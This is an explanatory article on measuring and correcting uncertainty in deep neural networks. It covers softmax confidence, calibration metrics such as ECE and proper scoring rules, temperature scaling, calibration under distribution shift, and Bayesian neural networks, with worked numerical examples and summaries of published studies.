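# Explaining and quantifying uncertainty in deep neural networks

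## What a deep network outputs and what uncertainty about it means

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets from examples. These networks analyze medical scans, help steer vehicles and generate text. In many of these tasks, the output is a list of possible answers, each with a number that looks like a probability. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies whether people can treat these numbers as probabilities and how to get better probabilities.

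The number beside the network's chosen answer is its confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer gives false assurance. High reported uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in before anyone acts on the answer. People who rely on a network also want an explanation. If it reads a chest X-ray, for example, 95% confidence doesn't show whether it based its answer on the lung or on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the film. They want a way to repair faults too, because measuring a fault does not remove it. And they want guarantees, because some failures are too serious to discover by trial. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) compare this to bridge building, where builders never settle for testing only the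 parts.

### Layers, logits and softmax

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called the bias. For example, a unit with inputs 0.5 and 2.0, weights 1.0 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1 computes 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.2. The unit then applies a simple nonlinear function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, this unit outputs 0.

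Many units side by side make a layer, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, write a layer as

f(u) = σ(Wu + b)

where u is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and σ the nonlinear function. The nonlinearity matters. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum. With it, a network with a single wide intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function, although it often takes fewer parameters to add layers than to widen one.

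The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers at all. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zₖ is the logit for answer k and K is the number of answers. Suppose a network uses chest X-rays to choose among three diseases, and its logits for one patient are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials add up to 11.212, and dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities.

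| Disease | Logit | Exponential | Softmax probability | Loss if this is the true disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| Lung cancer | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.10 | 2.32 |

The network's answer is pneumonia, with confidence 0.66. Only the differences between logits count: adding 5 to all three would leave every probability unchanged.

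### Training, and the data kept out of it

The last column of the table is the negative log likelihood, which many texts call cross-entropy. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize this loss. For one example it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training program averages the loss over all the examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average, adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average, and repeats.

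This loss is a good choice because, on average, it is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Imagine a very large number of X-rays that look alike to the network, 70% of which show pneumonia. If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 on all of them, its average loss is 0.76 (counting every other diagnosis as one alternative). At 0.7 the average loss is 0.61, the lowest possible. Duarte and colleagues give the general result that, over all possible functions and the full distribution of the data, the function with the lowest expected loss is the true probability of each answer given the input. This is the main argument for reading softmax outputs as probabilities. But the result describes an ideal case, and a real network has limited data and an imperfect search for its parameters.

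A flexible network can fit its training examples very closely and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to set the parameters. They use the validation set to make choices about the model, such as when to stop training or how many layers to use. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate performance on new cases. If they choose a model by its test score, they start to fit the test set too, and the score overstates how well the model will do on new cases. Critch and Krueger note that overfitting may go unnoticed if all the data are used for training. Nearly every measurement of uncertainty depends on held-out data, which is any data that the training program did not use to set the parameters.

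### Why numbers that sum to one can mislead

Softmax outputs sum to one because the formula divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. This is true even of a network with random parameters, so it is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

Multiplying the three logits in the X-ray example by three, to 6.0, 3.0 and 0.3, changes the probabilities to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.003. The ranking stays the same, so the network's answer and accuracy do too, but its confidence rises from 0.66 to 0.95 with no new information about the patient. Training can have the same effect. If the patient does have pneumonia, the larger logits reduce the loss on that image from 0.42 to 0.05, and a network that already classifies its training images correctly can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its logits. Classifiers are often overconfident, as Duarte and colleagues report. One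 common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out data.

Softmax also cannot assign any probability to "none of these". An X-ray of a healthy chest, or a photograph of a bicycle, still receives three probabilities that sum to one. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as almost every input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As the factor grows, the input eventually stays in one region that extends to infinity, where the gaps between the logits grow linearly with the factor. With two classes, a gap of 0.5 gives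 a confidence of 0.62, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but experiments in the same paper suggest that networks can still be overconfident on images unlike their training data. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then tested it on smoothed random noise. Its average confidence was 0.825 on the noise, compared with 0.949 on real test photographs. Confidence spread evenly over the ten classes would be 0.1. When they searched near each noise image for the input that gave the highest confidence, the average rose to 1.000.

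These results are from 2018, and partial remedies exist. The same researchers added noise images to the training data and penalized confident answers on them. This lowered average confidence on noise to 0.100 with no loss of accuracy on real photographs, though the theorem still holds for the retrained network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the architecture by adding a class that comes to dominate the original ones as inputs move away from the data, and it proves that arbitrarily high confidence cannot occur.

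Noise is an extreme case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to train or calibrate a network and the data it receives in use. Milder shifts are far more common. Duarte and colleagues describe a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on well-lit studio pictures and then used on pictures taken in a dim room through a scratched lens. Its error rate will differ between the two settings, and developers can't tell by how much from an estimate made on the studio pictures.

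Even a change in how common each answer is can make the probabilities wrong. Suppose the X-ray network was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and its outputs of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 were exactly right for that mixture. It is then used at a hospital where 10% of the cases are pneumonia, 45% tuberculosis and 45% lung cancer. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying each output by the disease's new frequency and rescaling the products to sum to one gives the correct probabilities, which are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Tuberculosis is now the most likely diagnosis, but the network, given the same image, still outputs 0.66 for pneumonia. This correction works only if someone knows both sets of frequencies and each disease looks the same on film as before.

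### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly separate two sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, given the inputs that the model sees. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them with a neat pair. A coin toss may come up heads or tails, and the best possible model of the toss can offer only probabilities. The Swahili word "kichwa" means either head or tail, and a person who knows no Swahili might also put the chance at 50%, but a dictionary would end that doubt at once. (It means head.)

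Both cases produce the same number, so we cannot distinguish them from a single softmax output. Training selects one setting of the parameters, and the network computes its output using only that setting. Other settings might fit the training data equally well and give quite different answers for this patient, but the output does not reflect them. In the terms of *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), such a model's uncertainty about the outcome is purely aleatoric, as if there were no doubt about the model.

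The difference matters when someone can postpone a decision. If the uncertainty is epistemic, a doctor may benefit from a second scan or a specialist's opinion, and a developer from more examples of the rare disease. If it is aleatoric, more X-rays of the same kind will not help. Researchers disagree about how cleanly the two can be separated. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modeling convention, since the same variability can be either epistemic or aleatoric depending on the model and its input features.

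### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier from 2019, got wrong. It labeled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%. Neither mistake proves that the confidence was faulty, because about 17 of every hundred answers given at 83% should be wrong. Checking whether a network's confidence is sound requires collecting many answers and counting how many are correct at each confidence level.

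A network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Critch and Krueger imagine a salesman who tells his clients that certain investments have "over a 95% chance of doubling", when only 65% of them have doubled. A client who knows that record will discount his next promise of 99%. Measures such as the expected calibration error (ECE) quantify this kind of gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

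A calibrated source can still be nearly useless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) puts it, "still not very informative". An umbrella problem in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) can be used to measure how much a more informative forecast would help. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. Carrying the umbrella therefore minimizes expected annoyance whenever the chance of rain is above 25%.

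With the constant forecast of 30%, a listener carries the umbrella every day and loses 70 units over 100 days, one for each of the 70 dry days. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on 20 of those days, 18 of which are wet, and 15% on the other 80, 12 of which are wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, but the listener now carries the umbrella only on the 20 days with a 90% forecast. The listener loses 2 units on the two dry days with the umbrella and 36 on the 12 wet days without it, for a total of 38.

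The second forecaster's predictions are also sharp, meaning that they differ from day to day in a way that tracks the weather. In medicine, the counterpart of the first forecaster would be a network that ignored the X-ray and reported the hospital's overall share of each disease for every patient. It would pass any calibration test on that hospital's patients.

### The same account for language models

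A language model is a deep network with the same kind of last layer. Its input is the text so far, and its possible answers are tokens, the words and fragments of words in a fixed vocabulary. The network computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The first and largest stage of training minimizes the negative log likelihood of the token that came next in the training text. If the text so far were "The apple on the table is", and the vocabulary held only "red", "green" and "yellow" with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities would again be 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

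To write a passage, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so it shrinks quickly with length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 0.36. The 0.66 for "red" estimates how often text of this kind continues with that word, not how likely a particular apple is to be red. When a true answer can be worded in several ways, its probability is divided among those wordings.

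Negative log likelihood on held-out text is still a standard measure of these models. Developers often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 0.66 would have a perplexity of about 1.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common measure for comparing AI developers and publishes OpenAI's record as a first step. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out portion of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The newest models are therefore much better at predicting OpenAI's code, but these results don't measure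 how often the models are right when they express 90% confidence in an answer.

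## Whether stated probabilities match how often the network is right

To check calibration, evaluators record a network's confidence in each answer on held-out data and whether the answer was right. They can summarize this record in several ways, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same network.

### Definition and reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the equation

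P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the network's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the confidence. In words, of all the inputs on which the network's confidence is p, it gets a share p right. The equation concerns only the top answer. A stricter definition makes the same demand of every probability in the output, including the 0.24 that the X-ray network gave to tuberculosis.

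The equation describes an average over all inputs, so it can hold even when the network is poorly calibrated for a particular group. Suppose a network makes 1,000 diagnoses with confidence 0.8, 900 for adults and 100 for children. If 747 of the adults' diagnoses and 53 of the children's are correct, the total is 800, so the network is calibrated at 0.8 even though only 53% of the children's diagnoses are correct. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a stronger condition called multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many chosen groups.

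Calibration matters to people who act on stated probabilities. Gopalan and Hu show that someone who knows only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to treat it as the true probability. In the umbrella problem, that person should carry the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%, even if a sharper forecaster exists.

A finite set of answers can't test the equation exactly, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two answers share the same value. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. If the network is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so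 a large gap may come from only a few answers.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The table shows the calculation for ten answers, six with confidence 0.9 and four with confidence 0.6.

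| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20. This network is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, but the ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Average confidence minus overall accuracy gives a signed gap of 0.78 − 0.70 = +0.08, which shows that the network is overconfident on average but lets the errors in the two bins partly cancel. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also consider the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.23 here.

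### Problems with the binned estimate

Putting all ten answers into one wide bin would lower the ECE from 0.20 to 0.08 without any change to the network or its answers, because errors of opposite sign offset each other when they fall in the same bin.

Narrow bins introduce a different error, because each holds few answers and its accuracy can differ from its confidence by chance. If a network is perfectly calibrated at confidence 0.8 and a bin holds one of its answers, the gap is 0.2 when the answer is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.32. The average gap falls to 0.13 with five answers and 0.03 with 100. The true error is zero in every case, but taking the absolute value turns chance deviations in both directions into positive error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the binned estimate as biased upward and dependent on the number and placement of the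 bins.

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a network's outputs canLead to a large change in ECE. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common types of case. Suppose patients of type A never have a disease and patients of type B always do. A network that outputs a probability of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. If its outputs change to 0.499 for type A and 0.501 for type B, the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, because each output now corresponds to a group whose true rate is 0 or 1. Binning doesn't solve this, because an even number of equal-width bins has a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two outputs and gives 0.499, while an odd number puts both outputs in the middle bin and gives 0.

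### Alternatives to binned ECE

The distance from calibration avoids this jump. It is the smallest average change in the outputs that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example it is 0.001, since moving every output by 0.001 brings them all back to 0.5. The distance is hard to compute because it depends on the inputs as well as the outputs. Gopalan and Hu describe a practical approximation called the smooth calibration error:

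smCE = max over w of |E[w(p) × (y − p)]|

Here E is the average over all cases, p is the output, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and w is a function that gives each output a weight between −1 and 1. If w could be any such function, the formula would give the exact ECE. The smooth version allows only functions whose value changes no faster than the output does. The outputs 0.499 and 0.501 must then have almost the same weight, so their errors nearly cancel and the result is about 0.0005. No measure computed from outputs and outcomes alone can distinguish every distance of at least 0.1 from every distance of at most 0.02.

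Despite its faults, the exact ECE limits how much people can lose on average by taking forecasts at face value. Gopalan and Hu show that, for yes-or-no outcomes and payoffs between 0 and 1, this average loss is at most twice the ECE, compared with the best possible use of the same forecasts. An ECE of 0.05 therefore means an average loss of at most 0.10 per decision.

Proper scoring rules need no bins either. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification*, defines them as losses that are lowest for a forecast of the true distribution. The negative log likelihood is one. Another is the Brier score, which adds up squared differences:

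Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. If the X-ray network outputs 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 and the patient has pneumonia, the score is 0.34² + 0.24² + 0.10² = 0.18. If the patient has lung cancer, it is 1.30. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score.

A proper score rewards both calibration and separating easy cases from hard ones. Berta and colleagues use a standard result that splits the average score into these two parts. If we treat each confidence in the ten answers above as the forecast probability that the answer is correct, the average squared error is 0.25. The calibration gaps account for 0.6 × 0.233² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.042 of this. The other 0.208 would remain even if we replaced every 0.9 with 0.67 and every 0.6 with 0.75.

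The split also lets us estimate calibration error by correcting the forecasts as well as possible and measuring how much the loss falls. V-ECE learns the correction from part of the data and scores it on the rest, so on average a poor correction can only lower the estimate. Earlier methods of this kind could measure the squared gap but not the absolute gap used in ordinary ECE. V-ECE measures the absolute gap by using a loss that changes with the forecast.

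To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 344 classifiers of tabular data and replaced the real labels with labels drawn from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, though it typically recovered only about 72% of the true absolute error. With two classes, ordinary ECE was about as accurate as V-ECE if every bin held the same number of predictions. Binned ECE is therefore still usable in simple settings with plenty of data, but is a poor way to choose between two networks whose calibration errors differ by a few thousandths.

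### Overconfidence in the networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues note that a 2005 study found neural networks well calibrated on tasks with two classes. In 2017, they showed that this was no longer true of the deeper networks of the time. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer network design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.165.

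The researchers then looked for design choices associated with poor calibration, without claiming to have established causes. Making a ResNet deeper or wider tended to reduce its errors but raise its ECE. Batch normalization, which standardizes the values passed between layers during training, slightly improved the accuracy of a 6-layer network but worsened its calibration. Strengthening weight decay, which penalizes large weights, improved calibration well past the point of best accuracy.

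Their explanation is that a network can overfit the likelihood without becoming less accurate on new images. Larger logits keep lowering the training loss, as in the X-ray example, but they also raise confidence on new images. Some of those confident answers are wrong, and they add heavily to the loss. The loss on an image is 3.0 if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. The average loss on new images can therefore rise while the number of mistakes falls. Guo and colleagues observed this late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet, when its loss on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

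### Temperature scaling and other corrections

The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended, temperature scaling, takes four steps:

1. Finish training the network and freeze its parameters.
2. Run it on held-out examples, and store the logits and the correct answers.
3. Find the one number T, called the temperature, that gives the lowest average negative log likelihood on these examples when T divides every logit before softmax.
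4. In use, divide all logits by that T.

Dividing the X-ray logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 by a temperature of 2 gives 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05. The probabilities change from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. A temperature below 1 makes the network more confident in its top answer, and at 0.5 its confidence in pneumonia would be 0.86. Changing the temperature doesn't affect accuracy because the order of the answers stays the same.

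The held-out data determine T. For example, a network with two possible answers might produce logits that always differ by 3, so its confidence is always 0.95. If only 80% of its held-out answers are correct, the average loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.80, which requires the logits to differ by ln 4, or 1.39. The best temperature is therefore 3 / 1.39 = 2.16, and it lowers the average loss from 0.65 to 0.50.

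Other corrections are more flexible. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the held-out accuracy of its bin. In the example of ten answers, it would change 0.9 to 0.67 and 0.6 to 0.75, reversing their order. Temperature scaling could not fix both bins because it moves every confidence in the same direction. Isotonic regression never reverses the order, so it would assign 0.70 to all ten answers. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of logits by a table of learned numbers and adds a learned constant to each result, which means learning 10,100 numbers for 100 classes.

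Guo and colleagues measured ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, before and after each correction:

| Data and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.132 |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.044 | did not converge |
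| News articles in 20 categories | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.091 |

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, did best on most of the image tasks. Matrix scaling made calibration worse for the CIFAR-100 networks because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier for each class, but the learned multipliers were nearly the same. Most of the miscalibration in these networks was therefore general overconfidence, which scaling by a single number could correct.

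### Newer networks and underconfidence

By 2021 the link between accuracy and overconfidence had weakened. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. These included Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with a design first made for language. Within most families, larger networks still had slightly higher calibration error, but they made fewer mistakes.

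The newer families kept their advantage after temperature scaling, so it was more than a difference in average confidence. The amount of pretraining, meaning training on a large general data set before the task, did not explain the advantage. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The researchers suspected the architecture mattered most.

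More recent networks tend to be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three older and three newer designs on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were systematically underconfident. The newer ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. The same method that made the overconfident networks of 2017 less confident can therefore make underconfident networks more confident, using a temperature below 1.

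Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they list architecture, pretraining data and training techniques as candidates. One technique that could contribute is label smoothing. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to discourage excessive confidence. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − λ + λ/K, where K is the number of classes and λ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001, so a network that matched it exactly would report a confidence of 0.90 even on images that it always gets right.

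ImageNet results don't carry over reliably to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. On all four tasks, the convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. This was true of the old ResNet as well as ConvNeXt. Among the correction methods, isotonic regression and one based on smooth curves had worked better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more dependable on the medical images.

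### Calibration under distribution shift

All these corrections assume that the held-out examples resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. In the earlier example of the network with two answers, temperature scaling set its confidence to 0.80, which matches its accuracy on clear images. If blur lowers its accuracy to 60% but leaves its logits unchanged, its confidence stays at 0.80, which is 0.20 too high.

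In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made an early large comparison of calibration methods under shift. Minderer and colleagues report that accuracy and calibration both deteriorated in that comparison as the data moved away from the training data, and that improvements on familiar data did not necessarily carry over. In their own study two years later, they saw the same general decline, but it was slower in the newest network families. Under shift, larger networks were also better calibrated than smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern on familiar images.

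Hekler and colleagues tested the underconfident networks of 2025 on ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. As the corruption grew, accuracy fell but so did ECE, because the networks had started with too little confidence for their accuracy and the loss of accuracy brought the two closer together. The same thing happened on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs gathered by the original procedure. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

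Correcting an underconfident network can make it overconfident on corrupted images. Suppose a network reports 0.80 and is right 90% of the time on clean images. Temperature scaling raises its confidence to 0.90. If fog then lowers its accuracy to 80%, the original 0.80 would have been correct, but the corrected network is overconfident by 0.10. Hekler and colleagues measured such an effect in EVA, one of the newer networks. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 and 0.034.

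Roschewitz and colleagues studied shifts that occur in practice, such as a different mammography scanner, a different stain on tissue slides or photographs from other locations. They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks. For single networks, correction worked best when they added pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out data used to set it. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shift.

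On five of the eight data sets, better calibration on shifted images came with worse calibration on familiar ones. We would expect this if a single temperature is used for two populations with different accuracies. Training with label smoothing and a penalty on overly confident outputs also improved calibration under shift, and on two data sets it halved the ECE of uncorrected networks. The textures often worsened the calibration of ensembles, which average several networks.

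Roschewitz and colleagues found that starting from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, improved calibration whichever correction they used. They compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, mainly on shifted images. Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining made no difference, but they compared different amounts on familiar images.

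Satellite images give a much less encouraging result. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 16 image networks, nearly all of them pretrained, froze their parameters and trained a new last layer for each of four classification tasks. They set the temperature on 400 clean images and then tested the classifiers under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and temperature scaling left the calibration error almost unchanged:

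| Pretraining data | ECE, clean images | ECE under cloud | ECE under cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The temperature was fitted on clean images, where confidence needed little lowering, so it could not correct for the overconfidence that cloud caused. Pretraining on satellite images did not prevent this overconfidence and may have made it worse, although the networks with and without that pretraining also differ in architecture and size. Confidence also became a poor indicator of which answers were wrong. Discarding the least confident tenth of the answers raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but this gain shrank toward zero as the cloud thickened.

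The clouds were synthetic. The researchers also retrained only the last layer, so full retraining might give different results. Still, an error of 0.4 is far too large to be an artifact of binning.

### Sources of the conflicting results

Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, point out that some studies find neural networks well calibrated and others do not. The change from overconfidence in 2017 to underconfidence in 2025 is mainly due to changes in the models. Minderer and colleagues plotted the ImageNet figures of Guo and colleagues beside those of newer networks and found a clear difference. Their main findings held when they repeated the analysis with the Brier score, the negative log likelihood and other versions of ECE, as did those of Hekler and colleagues. However, six networks are a small sample, and underconfidence in newer networks is only a tendency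 among designs trained in a certain way.

The choice of metric matters most when errors are small. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of answers, and Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers. A gap as large as that between LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet would appear with any of these choices. But on a set of Reuters news articles, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.0085 to 0.0091, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the binning or the division of the data might explain the increase. A correction can also improve one metric while worsening another. Lehmann and colleagues found that, under the heaviest cloud, temperature scaling lowered the negative log likelihood but raised ECE.

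Other findings conflict because the data differ. Vision Transformers were among the best-calibrated networks on ImageNet, but convolutional networks were better calibrated on medical images. Grefsrud and colleagues found that all six methods they tested, four of them based on deep learning, were well calibrated on artificial data with two classes, two input features and known probabilities. That test is far easier than sorting photographs into 100 classes, so it provides little evidence about the calibration of the networks of 2017.

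In nearly all the studies of distribution shift, confidence rises relative to accuracy as the images get worse, even though the studies' main conclusions seem to differ. An underconfident network therefore becomes better calibrated at first, while a calibrated one becomes overconfident.

Studies disagree on whether good calibration on familiar data predicts good calibration elsewhere. Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated architectures on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on shifted versions of it. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 satellite-image networks by expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images and again on cloudy ones. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two studies used different models and data. The satellite networks also had similar calibration errors on clean images, averaging 0.034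 in one group and 0.038 in the other, so their ranking on those images may have reflected little more than chance.

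## Estimating what a network does not know

Temperature scaling did not correct the satellite-image networks' overconfidence on cloudy images. A single softmax output doesn't show whether a network has learned anything about the kind of input it is given, so researchers look for two other signs. The first is disagreement between networks. If several networks fit the training data about equally well but give different answers for a new input, the data don't determine the answer. The second is how far the new input is from anything in the training data.

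### Averaging over plausible networks

Ordinary training picks one setting of the parameters, written w, and discards the rest. A Bayesian neural network keeps every setting and weights each by how plausible it is in light of the training data D. The developer first chooses a prior p(w), which usually favors small weights. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w′) p(w′) dw′

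Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with parameters w assigns to all the training labels together. To predict the answer y for a new input x, we add up the joint probability of y and w over every possible w:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y, w | x, D) dw = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The second step assumes that the training data affect the prediction only through w, and that an input without its label carries no information about w. The result is a weighted average of the predictions of all possible networks.

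Suppose a network had only two possible parameter settings, with equal prior probability, and they gave the training labels probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002. Their posterior probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2. If the first setting gives a new patient a 0.9 chance of pneumonia and the second gives 0.3, the combined prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

A real network has millions of parameters, and both integrals run over all of them. The nonlinear layers rule out an exact formula. Summing over a grid is also infeasible, because ten values for each of only 100 parameters gives 10¹⁰⁰ networks, and each would have to process the whole training set. Some probabilistic graphical models allow exact sums of this kind, but practical methods for neural networks either replace the posterior with something simpler or draw samples from it.

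### Approximating the posterior

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually one in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution, and searches for the member q closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The posterior is unknown, but an identity gets around this:

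log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the sum of the first two terms on the right shrinks the last term, the divergence from the posterior. A training program can estimate the first two terms. Each weight needs a mean and a spread, which, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, doubles the number of parameters to learn and adds work to both training and prediction.

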